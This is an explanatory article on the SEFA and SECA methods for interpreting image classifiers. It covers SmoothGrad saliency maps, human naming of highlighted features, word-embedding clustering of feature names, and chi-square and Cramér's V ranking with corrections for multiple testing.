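# Explaining image classifiers by testing human-annotated visual features against their predictions

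## What the method tries to explain

SEFA and SECA are two versions of one method for finding out what an image classifier has learned. People look at the parts of photographs that mattered to the classifier's predictions and write down what they see in ordinary words, such as "long hair", "orange stripe" or "flashing light". These words become columns of a table, and statistical tests identify the ones that tend to occur with a particular prediction. Soilis (2020) introduced the method in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) reworked it as SECA (SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis) in *What do You Mean?*, written for the Web Conference in April 2021. Among other changes, they tried using paid workers recruited online instead of annotators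 who knew the study. Both versions explain an existing classifier without retraining it.

### Classifiers and heatmaps

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and picks a label from a fixed list. The picture reaches it as numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. From these numbers the classifier computes a score S(c) for every class c on the list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

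P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k), where the sum runs over all classes k.

The predicted label is the class to which the classifier assigns the highest probability. The method explains this label even when it is wrong.

An image classifier learns its rule for turning pixels into scores. Training adjusts its internal weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled photographs, and any regularity in those photographs that improves the fit may end up in the rule. Balayn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that has to tell ambulances from moving vans, two classes from ImageNet, a public collection of millions of labelled photographs. The pair is a fair test because, as Soilis notes, the vehicles have similar colours and stand at similar angles, and differ in details such as coloured stripes and emergency lights. The classifier might use the cross and the flashing light, or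 it might use the blue sky behind the vehicle. If the ambulances in the collection happened to stand under blue skies, either rule could score well on it, but the rule based on the sky would fail at night. Accuracy on these photographs wouldn't show which rule the classifier uses, so one has to examine what goes into the prediction.

The usual tool is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the version on which SEFA and SECA build. They start from an easy case. Suppose the score were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(c) = w · I + b, with I the image written out as a long list of numbers. Then the size of each weight in w would give the importance of its pixel. A real network is far from a weighted sum, but very close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights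 of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

w = ∂S(c)/∂I, taken at the image in question.

Each pixel of a colour picture has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the map keeps the one with the largest absolute value. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network and needs no human labelling beyond the class names used in training. These maps are often noisy, so Soilis and later Balayn and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several slightly altered copies of the picture.

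A map of this kind keeps only absolute values, so a bright patch may count for the class or against it. More important here, the map shows only location. If the side panel of an ambulance lights up, the classifier might be responding to the colour orange, the shape of a stripe, the lettering, or the contrast between the paint and the white metal, all of which could brighten much the same pixels. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) likewise criticise standard saliency maps for showing where a model responds but not what it responds to there.

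In an example from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network labelled a picture of an ox "dalmatian", and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. A heatmap could have marked the animal's hide, but the reader would still have had to guess whether its colour, texture or outline caused the error. *Visual-TCAV* calculates the concept's contribution from the network's internal activity. In SEFA and SECA, people look at the highlighted patch and name what they see, so the annotators do some of the guessing that would otherwise fall to the reader.

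### One picture or a whole class

A saliency map is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction for one picture. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves towards a class across many pictures. Soilis illustrates the difference with a classifier that sorts photographs of pedestrians into male and female. "Why did this picture come out as male?" is a local question, while "Does the classifier associate a bag with the female class?" is a global one. He wanted to answer harder global questions about combinations of features, such as a white bag with long hair or a white bag without long hair. By his account, no existing method could answer those.

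Adding up heatmaps doesn't explain a classifier's overall behaviour, because the same pixel position can show different things in different images. Soilis points out that if pixel 200 is bright in one photograph and dark in another, we learn nothing about the classifier as a whole. An ambulance's flashing light may be at the top left of one photograph and in the middle of another, but the word "light" describes it in both. A reader could go through several hundred heatmaps and keep a mental tally, but Balayn and colleagues object to that burden. Naming the highlighted features makes it possible to count them instead.

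The method's results are "global" only in a limited sense. It finds features that separate the classes in the table from one another, but not everything that helps the classifier recognise an ambulance among the 1,000 classes it may know. In Soilis's vehicle data, for example, annotators named a tyre among the bright areas in 64% of the ambulance pictures and 61% of the moving-van pictures. The association between "tyre" and the predicted label was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the feature drops out of the results. Tyres may well still help the classifier to tell either vehicle from an unrelated class, such as a lobster.

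### Checking a hypothesis and exploring without one

Balayn and colleagues aim to support two tasks, which they call validation and exploration. In validation, an auditor tests a hypothesis, such as the one about the cross and the sky. In exploration, a developer who may have no hypothesis wants to know what the classifier has learned. Earlier methods tended to suit one task better than the other. TCAV measures the influence of a concept that the user supplies as a set of example pictures, so it suits validation. ACE gathers image patches automatically, so it suits exploration, but someone then has to work out what the patches have in common.

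A table of named features can serve both the auditor and the developer. The auditor tests one column, or builds a new one for a combination such as "cross and flashing light". The developer tests all the columns and reads the list of results from the top. Exploration matters even to people who think they know what to ask, because validation can only confirm or reject an idea somebody already has. But exploration can't test a feature that no annotator wrote down, because the table has no column for it.

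Researchers take a random sample of pictures, 300 in most of the experiments, and record the label the classifier predicts for each. Software produces a saliency map for every picture. Annotators draw boxes around the bright areas and name the element in each box ("cross"), then its attributes ("blue"). After some synonyms are merged, each name becomes a column in a table with one row per picture. A cell holds a 1 if anyone named that feature in that picture and a 0 otherwise. Another column holds the predicted label. A chi-square test on each feature column discards the features that look independent of the label. The rest are ranked by Cramér's V, the 0-to-1 measure of association used for the tyre figure.

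For the vehicles, the ranking included a feature that the auditor had not asked about. Balayn and colleagues first examined a classifier trained on all of ImageNet's classes. "Stripe" ranked highest, with a value of 0.5, and the features they list for this classifier include neither the cross nor the sky. They then trained the classifier further on only ambulances and moving vans. After that, "light" ranked highest at 0.61, and "cross" was some way down at 0.39. The sky is missing from this list too, which is mildly reassuring, but an auditor who asked only about crosses, lights and skies could easily have missed the stripe.

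### Association and reliance

The ranking lists features associated with the predicted label, which the classifier may or may not use. A feature is associated with a label if pictures with the feature get that label more often, or less often, than pictures without it, whatever the cause. The classifier relies on a feature if it actually uses it, so that changing the feature alone would change the output. Suppose that ambulances carry a cross right beside an orange stripe and that the heatmap highlights the whole panel. Annotators then name both features, and both are associated with the label "ambulance". The classifier relies on the cross only if painting it out, with the stripe left in place, would change the output.

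The saliency map narrows the gap somewhat because annotators describe only the bright areas, so a feature enters the table only where the score was sensitive to the pixels around it. That is better evidence than a count of everything in the photographs, which would describe the collection and might have little to do with the classifier. But the map only identifies the pixels, and the annotator's description of them can be wrong.

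The two Delft texts differ in how cautious they are on this point. Balayn and colleagues write that SECA shows the pedestrian classifier "primarily relies on the hairstyle", and especially on the stereotype of long and short hair. Soilis, who worked on the same task, noticed that in some pictures the heatmap marked only part of a person's hair, but the annotators still wrote "long hair" or "short hair" because they could see the rest of it. He says he doesn't know whether the classifier was sensitive to hair length or the annotators had added that detail themselves. His caution seems right. The table shows that the words "long hair" go with the prediction "female", which is useful to know, but it doesn't establish what the network computes from a patch of dark pixels.

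Testing directly whether a classifier relies on a feature requires changing the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) was an early example, covering parts of an image and recording how the classifier's output changed. Elisha and colleagues do this concept by concept. They blank out the region where a concept appears and compute the relative fall in the probability of the class, (p − p′)/p, where p is the probability before and p′ the probability after (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). If blanking the flashing light reduced the probability of "ambulance" from 0.8 to 0.2, the fall would be 0.75. The test is imperfect because the blanked region, such as a black hole in a vehicle's roof, is itself new to the picture. Still, it measures how the classifier responds to a change, which an association measured on unaltered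 photographs does not. The SEFA and SECA pipeline ends with the ranking and includes no such test.

### The classifiers in the experiments

All the experiments in the thesis and the conference paper used two networks, Inception-V3 (2016) and VGG16 (2014), which were standard choices at the time but are old now. Both are convolutional networks, which build up their scores by passing small filters across the picture. Many current classifiers are instead vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and pass information between every pair of patches.

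The method needs only a predicted label and a saliency map from the classifier, so it is not limited to convolutional networks. The map may be difficult to obtain from a transformer. Elisha and colleagues consider localised explanations substantially harder to produce for transformers, and they restrict their own concept heatmaps to convolutional networks. However, *SketchXplain* (2026) produces heatmaps for transformers with an adapted version of Grad-CAM, another widely used saliency method, so one could run the pipeline on a current model. The results from 2020 and 2021 come from tasks with two or three classes and give little guidance on how well the feature names would track such a model's behaviour.

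## Turning images into a table of named features

The main resource the method needs is people's time, so the first step limits how many pictures they have to look at. Soilis draws a random sample from the collection that supplied the classifier's training and test images. The sample has to be random because the later statistics treat it as typical of the whole collection. If someone chose the clearest ambulances by hand, flashing lights would look more common than they are.

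The sample may include some of the classifier's own training pictures. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so for his largest samples Soilis took the rest from the training set. Classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on pictures they have trained on, so a table built this way probably contains a smaller share of wrong predictions than the classifier would make in use.

The pictures also have to fit the network. The pedestrian photographs come from street surveillance cameras and vary in size. Soilis kept those at least 75 pixels wide, scaled them to that width and cut away everything below the top 75 rows. That leaves the head and upper body, so annotators can't name features lower down, such as shoes. The classifier receives the same crop, so the table isn't missing anything the classifier could have used.

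### From picture to heatmap

For each sampled picture x, software computes the saliency map described earlier, using the class c that the classifier predicted:

M(x) = ∂S(c)/∂x

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also mentions the noise in such maps. The noise appears because the derivatives can change sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person, and it leaves scattered bright dots that an annotator can't match to any object.

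SmoothGrad reduces the scatter by averaging. Smilkov and colleagues introduced it in *SmoothGrad* (2017), whose subtitle, "removing noise by adding noise", is an accurate description. The software makes n copies of the picture, adds a little random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εᵢ), where the sum runs over the n copies.

Each εᵢ is a new set of random numbers, one for every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Averaging mostly cancels out dots that depend on the exact pixel values and keeps areas that stay bright from copy to copy. A small number of random copies approximates the ideal average over all pictures close to x. There are far too many such pictures to include them all, since a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values that can vary.

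Both Delft studies set n to ten and σ to 5% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, which is about 13 steps of brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255. These settings are lower than those in *SmoothGrad*, which recommends 10–20% noise and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. Soilis chose them by eye, comparing noise levels from 5% to 50% and then numbers of copies from 2 to 100 on six random pictures from each task. He found 5% clear enough in nearly every case and saw hardly any change beyond ten copies. One exception was a pedestrian picture whose map became cleaner as he added more noise.

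The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so averaging ten copies leaves about 2.2 times as much random error as averaging fifty. That is probably tolerable here, since annotators look for patches, not single pixels. Soilis himself raises a more serious worry, that the settings may create patterns of their own and that a clean map may not be faithful.

The low noise level does keep more pixel values within the valid range, an advantage he doesn't mention. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to the added noise, which can push values outside that range. With 20% noise, a pixel value of 200 would exceed 255 in about 14% of the copies. With 5% noise, it would almost never do so, but a nearly white value of 250, which must be common on ambulances, would still exceed the limit in about a third of the copies.

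The kind of map used determines where the annotators look. Soilis tried two other kinds before settling on SmoothGrad. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network, produced noisier maps that mixed evidence for the class with evidence against it. LIME, which approximates the classifier around one picture with a simpler model, marked whole segments as equally important, and its results changed a lot with its settings.

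### What annotators see and write

Annotators see each photograph twice, once plain and once under a heatmap at 50% opacity. They need the plain copy because the heatmap can hide the photograph's real colours. The software also triples the width and height of the small pedestrian pictures to make blurred details easier to recognise.

The heatmap covers the whole picture, with the most sensitive areas in red, orange and yellow. Soilis chose this over showing only the brightest few per cent of the pixels because he wanted annotators to have some information about every part of the image. So annotators have to decide for themselves where a bright area ends, and two people may well disagree about a yellowish patch.

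Each box has one field for a single word naming the element and another for its attributes, separated by commas. A patch of dark hair might become "hair" with the attributes "short, black". The separate attributes field encourages people to mention colour, length and texture, which they might otherwise leave out. Balayn and colleagues prefer boxes to hand-drawn outlines because boxes are quicker to draw, although a box nearly always includes some pixels from outside the element.

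The one-word rule discourages sentences and makes the answers easier to process, but it is less suited to features that need several words, such as "the side of the vehicle", than to ones like "stripe". The trained annotators joined words into compounds such as "vehicle_side" and "lobster_claw", which a paid worker might not think to do.

Software could in principle name the features instead of people. Soilis tried DeepLabV3, which divides a picture into regions and labels each one. For one ambulance picture it returned "building, road, car, bus, van", which leaves out the stripe, the light and every colour. That was a fair reason to use people in 2020, but it is little evidence about current models that can describe an image in detail. Neither Delft study had such a model to test.

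Soilis has annotators describe features in free text instead of choosing them from a menu. A menu would have produced tidy data, but the person writing it would have decided in advance what annotators could find, and would have had to write a new one for every task. With free text, one person writes "cap" where another writes "hat", and someone has to reconcile the terms afterwards.

Free text is also harder for annotators. In a pilot with 20 pedestrian pictures and ten people, half of them with a computing background, participants said finding suitable words was difficult but became easier with practice. One suggestion was to recommend attributes. Soilis instead added example attributes and some harder sample annotations to the instructions. He accepts that the samples may steer people towards his own way of describing things, but thought the task would be confusing without them.

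Annotators aren't told the predicted class, the classifier's confidence, or what the classifier is for. If they knew that it sorted pedestrians by gender, they might look for signs of gender and ignore a bright patch of pavement.

Hiding the predicted label mainly stops annotators from looking for ways to excuse the classifier's mistakes. They can often guess the label anyway, because they can usually tell what an image shows, such as an ambulance, and the classifier is usually right. Hiding the label also had less effect in the main experiments than it would with outside workers, because the trained annotators were study authors who knew what each classifier was supposed to distinguish. They had agreed beforehand which features to annotate and what to call them, which made the wording consistent but brought back some of the influence that free text and hidden labels were meant to remove.

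### Checking and combining the answers

The annotation page rejects a picture if it has no boxes, a box has an empty field, or an element is longer than one word. These checks catch unfinished work but not wrong answers. The usual way to catch those is to include questions with known answers, which is difficult here because there is no agreed list of what a heatmap shows. Soilis suggests showing the same picture twice in a batch and checking whether the worker describes it similarly both times.

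For paid work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, he recommends using only workers who have completed at least 5,000 tasks with 95% of their work approved. They should also live in the United States or the United Kingdom, which makes fluent English more likely. Balayn and colleagues set the same task minimum and country requirement but accepted an approval rate above 85%. They gave each set of ten pictures to three workers and discarded answers from people who spent too little time on an image. Most workers who finished a set in under 15 minutes described only one or two simple areas per picture, while slower workers averaged 2.8.

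Workers took an average of 28 minutes per set. At that rate, 300 pictures with three workers each would take about 42 hours of paid work. A trained annotator needed three to five hours for the same number of pictures. Paid workers are therefore worth using only if they are much cheaper per hour or contribute something that one trained person can't. Balayn and colleagues stress the advantage of variety, since different people notice different things and know different words.

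SEFA combines several workers' answers by majority vote, keeping an element or attribute only if at least half of the workers gave it for that picture. SECA pools the terms, so one mention is enough. Suppose three people look at the same ambulance. One names the stripe and the light, another names only the stripe, and the third names the cross. A vote would keep only the stripe, while pooling would keep all three features.

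A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Say that each worker independently has a 40% chance of naming some small but real feature, and a 5% chance of making some particular mistake. With three workers, the chances of each ending up in the table are:

| Rule | Real feature | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35% | 0.7% |
| Pooling | 78% | 14% |

Pooling makes sense when the main danger is overlooking features, as it is for someone exploring without a hypothesis. Balayn and colleagues expect the mistakes to do little harm because the later tests discard features that have no significant association with the predicted label. That works for mistakes spread evenly across classes, but a mistake that people make mainly on one class, such as lobsters, will easily pass the tests. The thesis has no evidence on how well the vote works because a single trained annotator labelled each of its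 datasets.

### Merging different words for the same thing

Both versions first remove stray spaces, convert everything to lower case and run a spelling corrector. SEFA's user then handles synonyms, for example by specifying that "cap" and "hat" both count as "hat". Soilis found few synonyms, which is unsurprising when one person labels a whole dataset with names agreed in advance. Merging synonyms across hundreds of answers from strangers requires a more automatic method.

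SECA uses word embeddings for this. An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Training on a large body of text puts words that appear in similar contexts close together, so "belly" should be near "stomach". Balayn and colleagues took ready-made FastText embeddings and grouped the points with k-means clustering.

K-means starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

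Σ ‖v − μ(v)‖², summed over all words,

where v is the position of a word and μ(v) is the centre of its group. The word closest to the centre becomes the name of the whole group. For an answer of two words, such as "front light", SECA combines the group containing "front" with the group containing "light".

Someone still has to choose k. If it is too small, unrelated words share a column. If it is too large, "tooth" and "teeth" stay apart and each column has fewer entries than it should. Balayn and colleagues used the silhouette score, which compares a word's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group:

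s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance to the other words in the same group, and b is the average distance to the words in the nearest neighbouring group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.75 and the word is well placed. If the distances are swapped, the score is −0.75 and the word probably belongs in the neighbouring group. They looked for a k that gave no negative scores and similar results across the groups, and settled on 125.

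Most of the resulting groups were sensible. "Tooth" was grouped with "teeth", and "belly" with "stomach". But the lobster's "antenna" was grouped with words for network equipment. The embedding gives "antenna" the same position whichever meaning the worker intended, and in ordinary text the word presumably appears more often with words about radios than with words about shellfish. The silhouette score can't detect this kind of error because it measures whether words are close together in the embedding, not whether they describe the same thing in the photographs.

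The later statistics wouldn't remove this problem either. If workers write "antenna" mainly for lobsters, the column will still be associated with the prediction "lobster", even though it may be named after a piece of network hardware. The original answers are worth keeping because a person who reads them would see the problem at once.

Other groups lost detail or split things that belonged together. "Hand", "fingers" and "thumb" became one feature, which is harmless unless the classifier responds to fingers in particular. Workers labelled people's heads "boy head", "man head", "woman head" or "human head". The clustering grouped "human" with "animal" and put "boy", "man" and "woman" in a separate group, so similar heads contributed to different columns. The final ranking also depends on how finely the names divide the picture.

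### A small table

Suppose that annotators have described four vehicle pictures, invented here to show how the table works:

- Picture 1, predicted "ambulance": an orange stripe and a blue light.
- Picture 2, predicted "ambulance": a blue stripe and an orange light.
- Picture 3, predicted "moving van": an orange stripe.
- Picture 4, predicted "moving van": a black tyre.

A few of the possible columns would look like this:

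| Picture | stripe | light | orange | orange stripe | stripe AND light | NOT light | stripe AND NOT light | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ambulance |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ambulance |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | moving van |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | moving van |

"Stripe" and "light" are element columns, and "orange" is an attribute column. "Orange stripe" is a pair column, which requires both words to describe the same thing. Picture 2 has a blue stripe and something else that is orange, so a column for "orange AND stripe" would hold a 1, but the pair column holds a 0. SECA can also keep a longer description such as "hair-short-black" together while giving each of the three words its own column.

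The remaining columns are calculated from these. An AND column is the product of two columns, and a NOT column is 1 minus the original. An auditor can therefore test a new combination with almost no extra work, because nobody has to annotate the images again. Soilis reasonably regards this as the table's main advantage.

On its own, "NOT light" adds no information, since it is "light" with the 0s and 1s swapped. It becomes useful in a combination such as "stripe AND NOT light", which picks out picture 3. But Soilis found that many combinations, such as "NOT hair AND NOT road", added little, and he recommends reserving NOT for features whose absence matters.

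The number of columns grows quickly. One pedestrian table had 78 elements and attributes, or 273 columns once it included pairs. Soilis counts 1,265 possible questions for this task with AND combinations and 3,932 with NOT, all to be answered from a few hundred pictures.

Balayn and colleagues limit the number of columns by testing the simple features first, then building NOT columns and two-part AND columns only from features that show a significant association with the predicted label. This saves a lot of computation, but it can miss a pattern that exists only in a combination. For example, a classifier might label vehicles with both a stripe and a light, or with neither, as ambulances, and vehicles with just one of them as vans. If all four cases are equally common, neither "stripe" nor "light" is associated with the label by itself, so the exploratory search would drop both and never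 build the AND column that reveals the pattern. An auditor who already suspected the pattern could still ask for that column.

### What a zero means

A 1 records only that an annotator named the feature in a salient area, so a feature marked 0 may still be in plain view. Soilis says the values record whether a feature is present in the image, which is too strong. Annotators named no tyre in more than a third of his ambulance pictures, which is unlikely to mean that those ambulances had none.

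A 0 can have several causes. The vehicle may have no light, or its light may be in an area that the heatmap left dark. If the area was bright, the annotator may have overlooked the light or used a word that the clustering put in another column. With SEFA's majority vote, one worker may have named the light while the others didn't.

The table records a 0 both when a light is in a dark, unhighlighted area and when the annotator overlooked a light. The first case suggests that the prediction wasn't very sensitive to those pixels, but the second reflects only the annotator's oversight. "NOT light" therefore means that nobody named a light in the highlighted areas, and a strong association for that column doesn't show that the classifier responds to vehicles without lights.

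One could separate the cases by also recording everything visible in each picture, salient or not, in a second set of columns. But describing whole pictures would cost more, which is partly why Balayn and colleagues restrict annotation to the salient areas.

### Brightness instead of 0 and 1

Binary values treat a faintly highlighted stripe the same as a glaring one. SEFA also offers numeric values, which use the mean heatmap intensity inside the annotator's box:

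value = (1/|B|) Σ M̂(p), summed over the pixels p in box B,

where |B| is the number of pixels in the box and M̂(p) is the brightness of pixel p on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature that nobody named still gets a 0. For an AND combination, the value is the mean of the two features' values. NOT columns are available only in the binary version.

Soilis expected the numeric table to hold more information, and compared the two on 300 pictures per task. For the pedestrians, the two gave the same top ten features in almost the same order. For the vehicles, seven of the top ten features matched, but in a different order.

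The binary and numeric values can disagree, as one vehicle feature shows. Annotators named both a window and the side of the vehicle in 61% of the ambulance pictures and 31% of the van pictures, a clear association in the binary table. The average numeric values were much closer, at 0.039 for ambulances and 0.027 for vans, and the association was no longer significant. Dividing these averages by the percentages gives an average brightness of about 0.06 for ambulances and 0.09 for vans in the pictures where annotators named both. A smaller share of the van pictures had the combination, but their boxes were brighter, which largely offset the difference.

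It is less clear whether the extra brightness information reflects the classifier, because a box's mean brightness depends on how tightly the annotator draws it. If a box of 100 pixels contains 40 with a brightness of 0.6 and the rest are dark, its value is 0.24. A looser box of 200 pixels around the same bright patch has a value of 0.12, although the picture and the classifier are unchanged. The annotators found it harder to draw tight boxes on the noisier vehicle heatmaps, where the numeric and binary results also diverged. Some of the extra information may therefore reflect how the annotators drew the boxes.

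Soilis still considers numeric values promising for noisy maps, provided that annotators draw precise boxes and describe every highlighted area, however faint. This takes more work per picture. He used binary values for his remaining experiments, and Balayn and colleagues used only binary values. With binary values, an imprecise box does no harm as long as the annotator wrote the right word.

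## Testing and ranking the features

Once the feature table is finished, researchers test whether the feature in each column and the predicted label occur together more than chance would explain, and measure how strongly they are associated. Soilis uses a chi-square test for the first step and Cramér's V for the second, as do Balayn and colleagues.

### A worked example

In Soilis's pedestrian data, annotators named long hair in 51% of the pictures that the classifier labelled female and 5% of those it labelled male. If 300 pictures were split evenly between the two labels, that would be about 77 pictures labelled female and 8 labelled male.

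| | Predicted female | Predicted male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 77 | 8 | 85 |
| No long hair | 73 | 142 | 215 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

If long hair had nothing to do with the label, we'd expect the 85 pictures with long hair to split into 42.5 and 42.5, and the other 215 into 107.5 and 107.5. In general, the expected count E for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of pictures. The chi-square statistic measures how far the observed counts O are from the expected ones:

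χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E, summed over the cells.

Every cell here is 34.5 away from its expected count. The top two cells contribute 28.0 each and the bottom two 11.1 each, so χ² is about 78.

The p-value is the probability of getting a χ² at least this large if there is no association. Both Delft studies keep a feature when p is below 0.05, which for two labels means a χ² above 3.84. Long hair passes, with a p-value below one in a quadrillion.

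This calculation treats the pictures as independent. Soilis noticed that some people appear several times in the pedestrian collection, which breaks the assumption, but these repeats probably matter little in a small random sample. If everyone appeared five times among the 49,302 pictures, a sample of 300 would contain only about four pairs showing the same person.

χ² can't serve as a measure of strength because it grows with the number of pictures. If we doubled every count in the table, χ² would double too, although the percentages would stay the same. Cramér's V corrects for this:

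V = √( χ² / (N · min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

N is the number of pictures, r the number of possible labels and c the number of values the feature can take. A feature is either present or absent, so c is 2, the minimum is always 1, and the formula simplifies to V = √(χ²/N). For long hair that gives √(78.2/300), or 0.51.

Soilis reports 0.50, and the software probably accounts for the difference. He ran his tests with SciPy, a scientific library for Python, whose chi-square function applies Yates' correction to two-by-two tables by default. The correction moves each observed count half a unit towards the expected one, which lowers χ² to 75.9 and V to 0.503. It matters more for rare features. Annotators named red hair in 4% of the female pictures and none of the male ones, which gives a V of 0.14 without the correction, while Soilis reports 0.12. SciPy doesn't apply the correction when there are three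 labels, so scores from his two-class and three-class tasks are calculated slightly differently.

### What raises the score

When two labels are equally common, V depends only on how often the feature appears under each:

V = |p₁ − p₂| / ( 2 √( p̄ (1 − p̄) ) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. A big gap between the rates raises the score, which is what one would want. The effect of rarity is less obvious, and it shows most clearly in features that appear under one label only. Soilis's "fish" task has three classes: American lobster, great white shark and tench, a freshwater fish. If the three labels are equally common and a feature appears in a share p of the pictures with one label and in none of the others, the formula becomes

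V = √( 2p / (3 − p) ).

"Lobster claw" appears in 80% of the lobster pictures and in no others, and both the formula and Soilis give it 0.85. "Brown lobster claw" also appears only in lobster pictures, but in just 21% of them, and it scores 0.39. A lobster claw with spots appears in 4% of them and scores 0.17. In this table, a brown claw is as reliable a sign of the lobster label as any other claw, and it scores low only because the annotators seldom wrote "brown".

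V measures how strongly a feature is associated with the labels across all the images. This makes it a sensible summary of a classifier's general behaviour, but a poor way to find a rare feature with a decisive effect. Suppose 6 of 300 pedestrians carried a red bag and the classifier labelled all six female. Red bags would score 0.14 and rank near the bottom, although an auditor might be looking for exactly this kind of effect.

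V also has no sign. According to MathWorld's *Cramér's V*, for two labels it equals the absolute value of the phi coefficient, an ordinary correlation between two columns of 0s and 1s. In the pedestrian ranking, "long hair" scores 0.50 and "short hair" scores 0.44, but the scores don't show that these features go with opposite labels. A feature and its NOT column always get the same V, so they take up two places in the ranking.

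Printing the rates beside the score fixes this. Balayn and colleagues count how often each feature appears under each label, and these counts also show what the ranking leaves out. In the pedestrian pictures, annotators used the word "grey" for 59% of those labelled female and 68% of those labelled male. Grey is therefore common in the salient areas but barely separates the labels, with a V of about 0.09, too low to pass the test with 300 pictures.

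V also depends on the mix of labels. If the classifier labelled 90% of the sampled pictures female instead of half, and the rates for long hair stayed at 51% and 5%, V would fall from 0.51 to 0.28. Balayn and colleagues balanced the classes in their data, which avoids most of this problem. Scores based on pictures from a classifier in everyday use, where one label may be far more common, shouldn't be compared with theirs.

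### Thousands of tests on one table

A limit of 0.05 lets through one unrelated feature in twenty. An auditor with a single question can tolerate that, but the pedestrian table allows 1,265 tests, or 3,932 with NOT columns. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) gives the expected number of false positives as the limit times the number of patterns tested. If no feature were related to the label, about 63 of the 1,265 would still pass, or 197 of the 3,932.

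These figures are probably too high, because some columns are too rare to pass the test. A feature that annotators named in five of 300 pictures, all with the same label, has an exact p-value of about 0.06, so it would have to appear in a sixth picture to pass. In Soilis's pedestrian data, the average combination of features appeared in 2.5% of the pictures, or seven or eight in 300, so many combinations presumably appear in fewer than six.

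Both studies apply a second cut-off in addition to the 0.05 limit. Soilis looked at examples such as red hair and the spotted claw, judged that features with a V of 0.2 or less were probably accidents of the sample, and left them out of his later results. Balayn and colleagues use the same cut-off. With 300 pictures and two labels, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a χ² of 0.2² × 300 = 12, which has a p-value of about 0.0005. Among 3,932 unrelated features, only about two would reach this value by chance.

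The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. It limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive, to 5%. For 3,932 tests, the p-value must be below 0.000013, which requires a χ² of about 19 and a V of 0.25. The cut-off of 0.2 is a little more lenient. The top ten features in Soilis's pedestrian and vehicle rankings mostly score well above 0.3, and the lobster features score higher still, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them.

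That reassurance depends on the number of pictures and labels, because the cut-off stays at 0.2 while its meaning changes:

| Pictures | Labels | χ² at V = 0.2 | p-value | Chance passes per 1,000 unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 0.046 | 46 |
| 200 | 2 | 8 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 300 | 2 | 12 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 3 | 12 | 0.0025 | 2.5 |

With 100 pictures, the cut-off excludes almost no features that the 0.05 limit hasn't already excluded. With three labels, a feature can be unevenly spread in more ways, so it is more likely to reach the same score by chance.

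The cut-off also removes associations that are unlikely to be due to chance. In an experiment where the researchers added text to the pedestrian pictures, "coat" scored 0.19. Annotators had named a coat in 13% of the female pictures and 2% of the male ones. A score of 0.19 has a p-value below 0.01 with either 200 or 300 pictures. Balayn and colleagues suggest that the coat was next to the text and that the heatmap spilled over onto it. They also say that some low-scoring features may affect the classifier's behaviour, but only rarely. The association is real in both cases, so a reader would need a weak feature's p-value as well as its V to interpret it.

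### Better ways to control false positives

Bonferroni's correction is simple but too strict for this kind of table because it ignores the heavy overlap between columns. In Soilis's data, for example, "long" and "long hair" both score 0.50 because annotators used "long" almost only for hair, so testing both barely raises the risk of a false positive compared with testing one.

*Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) uses a procedure by Westfall and Young that accounts for the overlap. The procedure shuffles the predicted labels among the pictures but leaves the feature columns alone, which breaks any link between features and labels while keeping the links among the features. It then recalculates all the p-values, records the smallest and shuffles again. After 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, it sets the limit so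 that the smallest p-value falls below that limit in only 5% of the rounds. The paper is mostly about making this fast enough for billions of patterns. The pedestrian table would need at most about 39 million small tests, which an ordinary computer can manage.

The correction can also leave out features too rare ever to pass, because they can't produce a false positive, an insight that *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) credits to the statistician Tarone. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) states the resulting rule, which is to use the highest limit that, multiplied by the number of features able to reach it, is no more than 0.05. At Bonferroni's limit for 3,932 tests, a feature must appear in at least 17 of the 300 pictures to have any chance of passing. Leaving out the many combinations rarer than this would raise the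 limit, making it easier for the rest to pass.

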